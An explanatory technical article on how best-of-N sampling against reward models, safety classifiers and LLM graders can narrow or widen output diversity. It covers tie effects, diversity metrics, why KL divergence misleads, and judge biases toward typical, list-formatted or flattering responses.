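# Why best-of-N sampling against a reward or safety judge can lose output diversity

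## What are best-of-N sampling, judges and output diversity?

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better responses from a language model without retraining it. A program draws N responses to the same prompt, a judge scores each one, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The judge may be a reward model, a safety classifier or another language model instructed to grade them. The model that produces the responses is called the base model here, whatever training it has already had.

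People use best-of-N sampling because it is simple and because the kept response usually scores well above a single draw. But the selected responses may resemble one another more than the base model's ordinary responses do. In a bad case, most of them share one or two approaches, which researchers call collapse. Whether this happens depends on how the judge assigns scores and on what one means by diversity.

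### One prompt, step by step

Suppose someone asks for a dinner that takes half an hour to cook, and N is 4. The program sends the prompt to the base model four times. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next token (a word or part of one) at random, with more likely tokens picked more often, so the four responses are different recipes, for tomato pasta, chickpea curry, an omelette and fried rice. The judge reads the prompt with each response and scores the pasta 0.81, the curry 0.74, the omelette 0.55 and the fried rice 0.62. The user sees only the pasta recipe, because it scored highest.

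The notation of *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) makes this exact. For a prompt $x$, the model $\pi$ gives a probability distribution over responses. The program draws $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $\pi(x)$, computes the scores $r_i = r(x, y_i)$, and returns $y_{i^*}$, where

$$i^* \in \arg\max_{i} r_i .$$

The symbol $\in$ allows for ties, since several candidates can share the top score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) breaks ties uniformly at random, which is the usual rule. Each extra draw requires another full generation and brings a smaller gain than the one before, so N tends to stay small. The experiments below use 4, 8 or 16.

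### Three uses

The most direct use of best-of-N sampling is choosing an answer at run time. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques.

The same procedure can also build a fine-tuning dataset. A developer draws N responses to each of many prompts, keeps the best response to each and trains the model further on them. This is usually called rejection sampling, a term from computational statistics for drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample from and discarding the draws that fail a check. In an experiment in *C2* (2026), a paper on reward models, the judge picked the best of eight responses to each prompt, and these became training data for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

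Rejection sampling can keep the top response to each prompt or the top responses across all prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored responses to each. Strict best-of-N takes the top response to each prompt, which yields one training example per prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall instead yields two examples from the third prompt and none from the fifth.

The third use is synthetic data, where a model typically writes the prompts as well as the responses. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports that most such pipelines first sample a large amount of text and then filter out whatever looks poor. One variant in *GraphForge* (2026), a project that trains AI agents on office-style work, started from 2,000 synthetic queries, let a model attempt each one up to four times, and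 kept the attempt that the judge rated best if its score exceeded 0.95. This is best-of-4 sampling with a minimum score, and it is very similar to rejection sampling. In both cases, the selected responses affect more than the original query because another model learns from them.

### What judges return

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores given to responses to the same prompt, so it matters a good deal whether a judge gives four candidates different scores or the same one.

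A reward model gives the finest scores. Developers usually build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its output layer and attaching a new one that produces a single number. They train it on pairs of responses in which a person (or an AI system) has marked the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, set out the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

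$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If one response scores 2 and another scores 1, the model predicts that people prefer the first about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so only the difference between scores matters. The scores are continuous, so two different responses rarely get the same one.

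Safety classifiers are much coarser. The guard models in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, sort prompts and responses into safe and unsafe, though at least one of them, Octopus, adds a numerical score. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a middle label, "controversial", for responses that could become harmful depending on context or audience. A yes-or-no classifier can also give a finer score if it is a language model, because it assigns probabilities to "Yes" and "No" before it answers. *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of the variants of each word to estimate the model's confidence. Two responses that both count as safe can then get different scores.

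Language-model graders fall in between. A developer asks a general model to mark a response against a scale or a rubric, and the scale may be short: in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, a reasoning model graded harmfulness at four levels. But a long scale doesn't guarantee fine scores either. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The grader used only about 20 distinct values, and about two thirds of the pairs he compared tied. With four candidates per prompt, the top one nearly always shared its score with another. (His candidates came from several model set-ups, so this is a close cousin of best-of-N and not quite the thing itself.)

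Such ties can occur even when the grader can distinguish the responses. When Landesberg asked the same model which of two responses was better, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% on the same 7,000 pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gives each one. A grader that gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% would ordinarily report 7, but the average is 7.4. To estimate how often ties occur, one therefore has to know how the developer obtained the score, not just that a language model graded the responses.

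### Diversity within a prompt and across prompts

Diversity can mean that repeated answers to one question differ, or that answers to different questions differ. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, gave each a formula. Let $D$ be any measure that takes a set of texts and returns a number, let $M$ be the number of prompts, and let $O^i_\pi$ be a set of $K$ outputs that model $\pi$ gives to prompt $i$. Then

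$$\text{PerPrompt}_D(\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D\big(O^i_\pi\big), \qquad \text{CrossPrompt}_D(\pi) = D\Big(\bigcup_{i=1}^{M} O^i_\pi[1]\Big).$$

The first formula measures the spread of the $K$ answers to each prompt and averages over the $M$ prompts. The second pools only the first answer to each prompt and measures the spread of that pool. Kirk and colleagues used 500 prompts and 16 outputs for each. They write $N$ for the number of prompts, but this section uses $M$ to avoid confusion with the N in best-of-N.

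A model can have high cross-prompt diversity without any per-prompt diversity. If it always recommends the same pasta for dinner and always recommends Lisbon for a holiday, its answers still look varied across a varied set of prompts, because the questions differ. Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-N's cross-prompt diversity was similar to or above the base model's on two of three metrics, but this doesn't establish how diverse its answers to a single prompt are.

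Per-prompt diversity is also easy to mismeasure, because the N candidates in one run show how varied the base model's responses are. Measuring the diversity of the *selected* responses requires repeating the whole run and comparing the winners. With N = 16, collecting 16 winners takes 256 draws per prompt.

### What the common metrics see

The formulas leave $D$ open, and the usual choices pick up different things. Here are four invented responses to the dinner prompt:

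- Make pasta with tomato sauce.
- Try spaghetti in marinara tonight.
- Boil some noodles, then add crushed tomatoes.
- How about penne and red sauce?

The oldest kind of metric measures variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. For single words, the four responses contain 23 words, of which 22 are different (only "sauce" repeats), so they score 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, even though every response proposes pasta with tomatoes. The set "Make pasta tonight", "Make curry tonight", "Make tacos tonight" and "Make soup tonight" scores only 0.5, although it proposes four different dinners.

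The plain ratio also favours short outputs, because longer texts naturally repeat more words. Kirk and colleagues therefore use a corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which compares the number of different n-grams with the number expected by chance at that length.

Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The metric is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses, where cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match. The four pasta responses should score fairly low.

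Entailment-based diversity is meant to detect disagreements that a comparison of topics can miss, such as the one between "salt the water" and "never salt the water". It uses a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) calculates the similarity of a pair of responses as the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, and the diversity score as 1 minus the average similarity. A score near 0 means that the responses imply one another, 1 means that they are logically unrelated, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments.

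Karouzos and colleagues found a real case like the pasta example when they compared the pretrained version of Olmo 3, an open model, with a version trained further to reason before answering. On story-writing prompts, the wording became more varied (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) while the stories became more alike (embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20). Training caused this change, not best-of-N, but it shows that measuring only wording could show a rise in diversity when the content has become less diverse.

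Output length is still a problem for most of these metrics. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences between models on instruction-following tasks. They suspected that the metrics, which were designed for outputs of about a sentence, work poorly on longer ones.

### Entropy, effective number and KL divergence

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over a set of outcomes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j .$$

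Say a model suggests only pasta or curry. If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.33, and if the model always suggests pasta, it is 0.

Those numbers are hard to interpret by themselves, but their exponential, $e^{H}$, gives the effective number of outcomes. This is 2 for the even split and about 1.38 for the 90/10 split, so although two dinners are possible in the second case, the spread is closer to that of a model with only one. Ecologists use the same quantity to calculate an effective number of species.

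Output diversity depends on what counts as one outcome. The four pasta responses are four outcomes if each distinct string counts separately, but one if we count modes, which are groups of responses that share the same content or approach.

The Vendi score extends the effective number to cases where nobody has sorted the responses into groups. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start from a table $K$ of the similarities between all pairs of $n$ samples, with 1 for identical items. They divide the table by $n$, find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ (which then sum to 1, as probabilities do), and compute

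$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

If similarity is 1 for the same dish and 0 for different dishes, the non-zero eigenvalues are the share of each dish. Four pasta responses score 1, four different dinners score 4, and three pastas with one curry score about 1.75. With text, the similarities usually come from embeddings and take values in between, so the score misses whatever the embeddings miss. It also doesn't measure quality. Four unrelated strings of nonsense would score very high, which is why Friedman and Dieng want a quality metric used alongside it.

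KL divergence, by contrast, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a selected distribution $q$ and a base distribution $p$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_j q_j \ln \frac{q_j}{p_j},$$

in units called nats. If the base model splits evenly between pasta and curry and selection turns that into 90/10, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. Readers sometimes take a large KL as a sign of lost variety, but it isn't one. Moving the other way, from 90/10 to an even split, gives about 0.51 nats, and the effective number *rises* from 1.38 to 2.

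If the new distribution gives any probability to a response the old one could never produce, the divergence is infinite. This can't happen with best-of-N because, as Wahi points out, every response it returns came from the base model. Best-of-N also doesn't rule out any dinner the base model could suggest. All four draws could be the same omelette recipe, which would then be returned whatever its score. Selection can still reduce variety, even though exactly the same responses are possible before and after it.

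## How does picking the highest score change the spread of outputs?

Selection changes variety only by making some responses more likely and others less likely. A short formula gives the size of each change from only N and the rank of the response's score. Selection can narrow the spread, leave it unchanged or widen it, depending on which responses score well.

### The selected distribution

We can line up every response the base model could give to a prompt, from the lowest score on the left to the highest on the right. Each response takes up a stretch as long as its probability, so the line has length 1. Drawing a response is then like picking a random point on the line and taking the response at that point. Best-of-N picks N random points and keeps the one furthest to the right. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive the selected distribution this way in *Theoretical Guarantees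 on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

The rightmost of N points lies to the left of position $F$ only if all N points do, and the chance of that is $F^N$. As $F$ increases, this chance grows at the rate $N F^{N-1}$, whereas for a single draw the rate is 1 everywhere. If the scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, the probability of a response after selection is therefore

$$q_N(y) = p(y)\, N F(y)^{N-1},$$

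where $p(y)$ is its probability under the base model and $F(y)$ is the share of the base model's outputs that score below it.

With N = 4, a response in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely ($4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$), one that outscores 90% of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the very best becomes 4 times as likely. Responses above $F \approx 0.63$, the top 37%, become more likely, and the rest become less likely. With N = 16, only the top 17% become more likely, and the middle response keeps about one two-thousandth of its base probability. The response that outscores 90% of the others has 3.3 times its base probability, only slightly more than with N = 4.

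Raising N therefore does more to remove mediocre responses than to promote good ones. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a paper on training a model to imitate best-of-N, explain this by writing the multiplier, up to a constant, as $e^{(N-1)\ln F}$. This treats each response as if it earned a reward of $\ln F$, which falls towards minus infinity for the worst responses but is fairly flat near the top.

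The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, as *Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on when best-of-N starts to backfire, also points out. A tiny preference can therefore greatly affect diversity. If a judge scores every pasta recipe 0.001 above every curry, selection favours pasta as strongly as if the gap were 100 points. The effect is weaker only if the scores overlap, so that some curries score higher than some pastas.

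### When scores tie

Many judges give the same score to a large number of responses, which then share one stretch of the line. Let $F^-$ be the share of base outputs that score strictly below the group and $F$ the share that score at or below it. The group wins if the rightmost point falls between the two, which has probability $F^N - (F^-)^N$. Random tie-breaking then divides this probability among the group's members in proportion to how likely they already were. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each member by

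$$w_N = \frac{F^N - (F^-)^N}{F - F^-}.$$

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio by counting ties. If $t$ of the other N − 1 candidates tie with a response and the rest score lower, the response wins with probability $1/(t+1)$. Averaging over how often each $t$ occurs gives the formula above. When the group is very small, $F$ and $F^-$ nearly coincide and the ratio again approaches $N F^{N-1}$.

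Ties can make selection much weaker. Suppose a judge either passes or fails each recipe, and 80% pass. For those that pass, $F^- = 0.2$ and $F = 1$, so the multiplier is 1.248 at N = 4. The multiplier can't exceed 1.25 however many candidates the program draws, because once the failures are excluded, all the remaining recipes have the same score. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) also notes that ties cap how far best-of-N can move from the base model.

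### Limits on what selection can do

Best-of-N multiplies the probabilities of equally scored responses by the same factor, so their relative shares and the variety among them stay the same. If pasta is three times as common as curry among the recipes that pass, it is still three times as common among the passing recipes that best-of-N returns.

No response can become more than N times likelier, either. Schweisthal and colleagues show this by writing the ratio as a sum of N terms,

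$$w_N = F^{N-1} + F^{N-2}F^- + \dots + (F^-)^{N-1},$$

none of which can exceed 1. The intuition is that N draws give a response only N chances to appear, and it can't win without appearing. A response with a base probability of zero stays at zero.

The largest probability therefore grows by at most a factor of $N$, so its logarithm rises by at most $\ln N$. If the exact text of the base model's most likely recipe has a probability of one in a million, no recipe has a probability above 16 in a million after best-of-16. With long responses and a practical $N$, selection can't make a system keep repeating one exact text unless the base model was already close to doing so.

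A mode that starts with 60% of the probability can take over almost completely, even though no single text in it becomes more than N times likelier. After selection, a mode with initial share $s$ can have a share of at most $1-(1-s)^N$, the chance that at least one candidate belongs to it. With $s$ = 0.6 and N = 4, that is 97%. The outputs can therefore collapse into one mode while hardly any two of them share the same wording.

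The $\ln N$ limit does not apply to entropy either. Suppose a base model gives one stock recipe half the time and otherwise picks evenly from a million others. The effective number of recipes is 2,000. If the judge scores the stock recipe above all the others, which tie, then best-of-2 raises its probability only from 50% to 75%, but the effective number drops to about 55. Entropy falls by 3.6 nats, far more than the limit of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ would allow.

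### Three kinds of dinner

A mode's share after selection is its base share times the average multiplier of its responses. Suppose 60% of the base model's dinner suggestions are pasta (mode A), 30% are curry (mode B) and 10% are omelettes (mode C). The effective number of modes is then 2.45.

If scores are independent of mode, the shares never change. For example, if a judge scores only how clear the instructions are, and clear instructions are equally common in all three kinds of recipe, then every mode has the same mixture of high and low ranks, so its average multiplier is 1. The recipes get clearer as N rises, but the program still returns pasta 60% of the time at N = 1,000.

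Now suppose that every omelette outscores every curry and every curry outscores every pasta. With N = 4, pasta wins only if all four candidates are pasta, which has probability $0.6^4$, or 13%. An omelette wins if at least one appears, which happens 34% of the time, and curry wins the remaining 53%. The effective number rises to 2.64 because selection has moved probability away from pasta, which had more than a third of it, to the other two dishes. At N = 16, however, omelettes win 81% of the time and pasta almost never wins, so the effective number falls to 1.62.

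If the order is reversed and pasta ranks first, there is no initial rise. At N = 4, pasta wins unless all four candidates are something else, so it makes up 97.4% of the selected outputs. Curry falls to 2.6% and omelettes to 0.01%, and the effective number is 1.13.

The effective number of modes in each case, with the highest-scoring mode listed first, is:

| Order of the scores | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
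|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to mode | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Omelette, curry, pasta (C, B, A) | 2.45 | 2.84 | 2.64 | 1.62 |
| Omelette, pasta, curry (C, A, B) | 2.45 | 2.16 | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| Pasta, curry, omelette (A, B, C) | 2.45 | 1.61 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The third row uses the shares and order of an example in Beirami and colleagues' paper, which they used to study win rates rather than diversity. The rarest mode scores highest, but diversity falls from the start. Pasta still outranks curry, so at N = 4 pasta makes up 65% of the outputs and curry less than 1%. Ranking a rare mode highest isn't enough to widen the spread if selection also nearly eliminates another mode of moderate size.

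A result in Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a general test. Liu studies reinforcement learning, which he models as multiplying the starting probability $w_0$ of each strategy by $e^{\tau f}$, where $f$ is how well the strategy scores and $\tau$ measures how far training has gone. (Sessa and colleagues' version of best-of-N has the same form, with $\ln F$ as the score and N − 1 in place of $\tau$.) Entropy then changes at the rate

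$$\frac{dH}{d\tau} = -\mathrm{Cov}(f, \ln w_0) - \tau\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

At the start $\tau$ is 0, so only the covariance matters. Entropy rises at first if high scores tend to go with low starting probabilities, and falls if they tend to go with high ones. The variance term always pushes entropy down, and its weight grows with $\tau$. We can apply the same test to the dinners by using the average of $\ln F$ within each mode as that mode's score. The test predicts an initial rise for the omelette–curry–pasta order and an initial fall for the other two, which matches the table.

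Whether selection appears to increase or reduce diversity also depends on which values of N are compared. In the omelette–curry–pasta case, the effective number peaks at N = 2, is still slightly above the base model's at N = 5 and drops below it at N = 6. Researchers who compared only N = 1 with N = 4 would conclude that selection increases diversity, but they would conclude the opposite if they compared N = 1 with N = 16. Repeating the selection has a similar effect to raising N. Sessa and colleagues note that applying best-of-4 to the winners of earlier best-of-4 rounds is the same as best-of-16.

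Wahi's five-output example shows the same contrast. The base probabilities are 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, which give an effective number of 3.14. At N = 4, a faulty scorer that gives rarer outputs higher scores raises the effective number to 3.48, and another that gives the most common output the highest score lowers it to 1.31. The extra variety doesn't mean the first scorer is a good judge. With enough candidates, it selects the rarest output almost every time, and that output has a true quality of only 0.1, against an average of 0.31 for the base model.

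### Partial preferences

Few judges will place every recipe of one kind above every recipe of another. With two candidates, it is easy to see what a weaker preference does. If a mode has share $s$ and its responses beat responses from outside it with probability $w$, its share after best-of-2 is

$$s^2 + 2s(1-s)\,w.$$

Both candidates belong to the mode with probability $s^2$, and then the mode is certain to win. Exactly one belongs to it with probability $2s(1-s)$, and then the mode wins with probability $w$. For pasta, with $s = 0.6$, a win rate of 50% leaves the share at 60%. A win rate of 60% raises it to 65%, 75% raises it to 72%, and 100% raises it to 84%.

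A coarse judge can also have a partial preference, but its effect stops growing as N increases. Suppose the judge that passes 80% of recipes passes all the pastas but only half of the curries and half of the omelettes. As N grows, the shares approach those among the passing recipes, which are 75% pasta, 19% curry and 6% omelette. The effective number settles at about 2.02 by N = 4. With continuous scores, by contrast, selection keeps narrowing towards the highest-scoring recipes. If those are mostly pasta, even a modest average preference for pasta can eventually lead to collapse.

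### Estimating the selected shares

With real models nobody knows the shares in advance, and repeating the whole best-of-N run to collect enough winners is expensive. Schweisthal and colleagues use a cheaper method, which is to draw one pool of $m$ responses and consider every possible group of N within it. If $E$ responses in the pool score at or below a given score and $L$ score strictly below it, the share of groups in which that score wins is

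$$\frac{\binom{E}{N} - \binom{L}{N}}{\binom{m}{N}}.$$

Suppose a pool of 20 dinners has 12 pastas, 6 curries and 2 omelettes, and the omelettes score highest. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four dinners, 3,060 contain no omelette. Best-of-4 picks an omelette in the remaining 36.8%, which is the estimate of the omelettes' share. The true share is 34.4%. The estimate from any single pool will be a little off, but the estimates are right on average, and the same pool can be used for every N up to its size.

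Schweisthal and colleagues developed this method to estimate how well the selected responses perform on a task, but the same weights also give each mode's share of those responses if someone has sorted the pool into modes. An effective number calculated from a small pool tends to be slightly too low, because random variation makes the estimated shares look more concentrated than the true ones.

### Why KL divergence doesn't measure lost diversity

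Papers on best-of-N often report its KL divergence from the base model. For continuous scores, this is the average of $\ln(N F^{N-1})$ over the selected responses. Since $\ln F$ averages $-1/N$ among the winners, the result is

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

That is 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64. Many papers treated this expression as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that in general it is only an upper bound. A real response covers a stretch of the line rather than a single point, so its multiplier is an average over that stretch. Averaging evens out the multipliers, which can only bring the selected distribution closer to the base model. Beirami and colleagues assume that no two responses have the same score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), which studies a softened form of best-of-N, reports that later work by Mroueh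 obtained similar bounds without that assumption.

The bound is nearly exact if every response is unlikely. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the true value is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$ below the bound. With N = 16 and $\delta$ at one in a million, the gap is less than 0.0005 nats. Most long answers should meet this condition.

The bound becomes loose if the highest-scoring response is already common. When that response has a base probability of $\varepsilon$, no multiplier can exceed $1/\varepsilon$, so the divergence can't exceed $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while the bound keeps growing with N. In Beirami and colleagues' simplest example, which has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but the bound reaches 3.17 at N = 64. They saw a similar gap in Gemma 9B on prompts that allow little variation, such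 as a question about the capital of France. The bound was already loose there at around N = 20.

We couldn't tell how much diversity had been lost even from the exact divergence. With continuous scores, the divergence depends only on N, so at N = 4 it is 0.64 nats for every judge. But the judge that ignores modes leaves 2.45 effective modes, the one that puts omelettes first leaves 2.64, and the one that puts pasta first leaves 1.13.

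The divergence between the shares of the modes isn't a reliable measure of lost variety. At N = 4, it is 0.52 nats with the omelette–curry–pasta order, where variety rises, but only 0.41 nats with pasta first, where variety nearly disappears.

An identity shows what is missing:

$$H(q) - H(p) = \Big[\sum_j q_j \ln\frac{1}{p_j} - \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{1}{p_j}\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

$\ln(1/p_j)$ measures how surprising outcome $j$ is under the base model, so the bracket is how much more surprising the selected outputs are, on average, than ordinary ones. With the omelette–curry–pasta order, the bracket is 0.59 nats, which exceeds the divergence of 0.52, so entropy rises by 0.07. With pasta first, it is −0.37 because selection favours outputs that were already common. Both terms then lower entropy, which falls by 0.78.

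KL divergence does equal the lost entropy if the bracket is zero, as it always is when all outcomes start out equally likely. This special case may be the source of the confusion. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* relies on it when converting the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, into an effective number of candidates in a pool where each candidate starts with equal weight. Language models are far from uniform over modes, so the shift towards or away from common outputs has to be measured separately.

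### Features that vary by degree

Some of the variety in responses doesn't fall into modes. Recipes can be more or less spicy, and answers can be longer or shorter. The standard model for this case assumes that the score and the feature both follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of $\rho$. One can then split the feature into two parts:

$$X = \rho S + R,$$

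where $S$ is the score and $R$ is a remainder that is independent of the score and has variance $1-\rho^2$. Best-of-N replaces $S$ with the highest of N scores, whose variance $v$ is less than 1, but it leaves $R$ untouched. The variance of the feature among the selected responses is therefore

$$1 - \rho^2(1 - v).$$

Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, uses this result to speed up searches in large databases and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos.

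At N = 10, $v$ is 0.344. A feature with a correlation of 0.3 keeps 94% of its variance, and one with a correlation of 0.9 keeps 47%. The share of variance lost is proportional to the square of the correlation, so weak correlations hardly narrow the spread. The average still shifts by $\rho$ times the expected highest score, which is 1.54 at N = 10. With $\rho$ = 0.3, the average recipe becomes spicier by nearly half a standard deviation, but the recipes differ in spiciness almost as much as before.

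Drawing more candidates reduces the feature's variance further, but slowly. Pham notes that $v$ approaches zero at a rate of about $1/\ln N$, and at N = 100 it is still around 0.18. Even with unlimited candidates, the remainder $R$ keeps its full variance, so the feature's variance never falls below $1-\rho^2$ of its original value. This minimum is 91% for a correlation of 0.3 and 19% for a correlation of 0.9.

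In this model, a broad metric can also miss the effect. Suppose responses vary along 100 independent features, each with variance 1. The squares of the features' correlations with the score can't add up to more than 1, so the total variance lost at N = 10 is at most 0.656 out of 100. If the judge scores only spiciness, the recipes may become much more uniform in spiciness while the overall spread falls by less than 1%, and the average distance between embeddings would barely change.

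These figures depend on the Gaussian assumption, under which selection can never increase the variance of a feature, but it can under some other distributions. Suppose the judge scores only spiciness, which follows an exponential distribution with variance 1, so that most recipes are mild and a long tail of them are hotter. The variance among the winners is then $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N^2}$, which is 1.55 at N = 10. The selected recipes differ more in spiciness than the base model's because the mild recipes were all much alike and the hot ones are far apart.

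## What in a judge's scores makes the outputs converge?

Best-of-N narrows the outputs when the highest scores go to responses that are already common, and this can happen even if they score only slightly higher than the rest. The effect therefore depends on which features separate high scores from low ones among responses to the same prompt. Some judges favour conventional responses or a particular style, and some score one answer above another when people consider them equally good. Many judges are also so imprecise that selection is partly random, which limits the loss of diversity.

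### Typicality bias

People tend to like text more when it is familiar and easy to process. If the annotators who compare responses share this tendency, a reward model trained on their choices can learn it too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

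Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a pretrained model assigns to it. The noise $\epsilon(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it can't change the order of the candidates. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more conventional of two equally good responses gets the higher score.

Good responses may be more probable than bad ones, so a simple correlation between probability and preference wouldn't establish a bias. To control for correctness, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They used the average log-probability per token to keep length from dominating the comparison.

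The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A response one standard deviation more typical than its alternative had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating, which turns an even chance into about 59%. Correctness is only one part of quality, though. A clear explanation may be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one, so the estimate could partly reflect real differences in quality.

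Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and tested them with five pretrained models. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so this is weaker evidence. One of them, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements, which suggests that the pattern isn't confined to human annotators.

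Even a 59% preference for the more typical response can cause collapse, because people's choices vary while a reward model gives a response the same score every time. A reward model that fitted these choices perfectly would score the more typical response about 0.35 higher. If the two responses were otherwise equal, best-of-N would pick the typical one every time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias, and that more preference data doesn't remove it.

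Selection favors typical responses more strongly when the candidates differ less in quality. Suppose quality and typicality are independent and Gaussian. If one standard deviation of quality adds 1 point of reward and one of typicality adds 0.35, typicality has a correlation of 0.33 with the score. Best-of-10 then makes the average selected response half a standard deviation more typical, but typicality keeps 93% of its variance. If one standard deviation of quality adds only 0.2 points, the correlation rises to 0.87, the average shifts by 1.3 standard deviations, and typicality loses about half its variance. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that typicality acts as a tie-breaker. It should therefore matter most in tasks such as joke-writing, where many answers are about equally good.

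They derived the consequences for reinforcement learning rather than for best-of-N. If every response is equally good, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A small $\alpha$ therefore has a small effect unless $\beta$ is small too. With best-of-N, by contrast, any positive $\alpha$ makes the program return the most probable of N equally good candidates.

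It is less clear that the most probable *text* belongs to the most common *mode*. A base model might suggest pasta 60% of the time in thousands of different wordings, each rare, but describe its occasional omelettes in nearly the same words each time. A bonus for probable text would then favour the omelettes and could at first make the mix of dinners more even. Conventional content and conventional wording probably go together more often than not, but Zhang and colleagues' test doesn't establish this. The test also measures the bias in preference data, not in trained judges' scores.

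### Preferences for a style

Typicality bias favours a different response for each prompt, because what is typical depends on the question. A preference for a style can make the answers to all questions more alike. If a judge favours numbered lists, a recipe, a holiday plan and advice on buying a bicycle may all come back as numbered lists.

Measuring such preferences requires changing the style of a response without changing much else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then had each rewritten response revised to remove the feature, so that both members of a pair had been through the same process. They used 100 queries per feature and collected three human judgements for each pair.

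The preference models, which included reward models and language-model graders, favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices but at −0.12 with people's choices.

People mostly shared the preference for lists, however, so reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people on more than 50% of pairs. Graders also chose the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A judge can therefore make answers more alike by following people's taste as well as by departing from it.

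Bharadwaj and colleagues found a possible source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. When only one of two responses contained a list, annotators chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. As with typicality, a reward model can turn such a tendency into a nearly fixed rule, because it adds a similar bonus to each response that contains a list. The 65.5% and 89.5% figures aren't directly comparable, though, because ordinary pairs differ in many ways and the rewritten pairs differ mainly in one.

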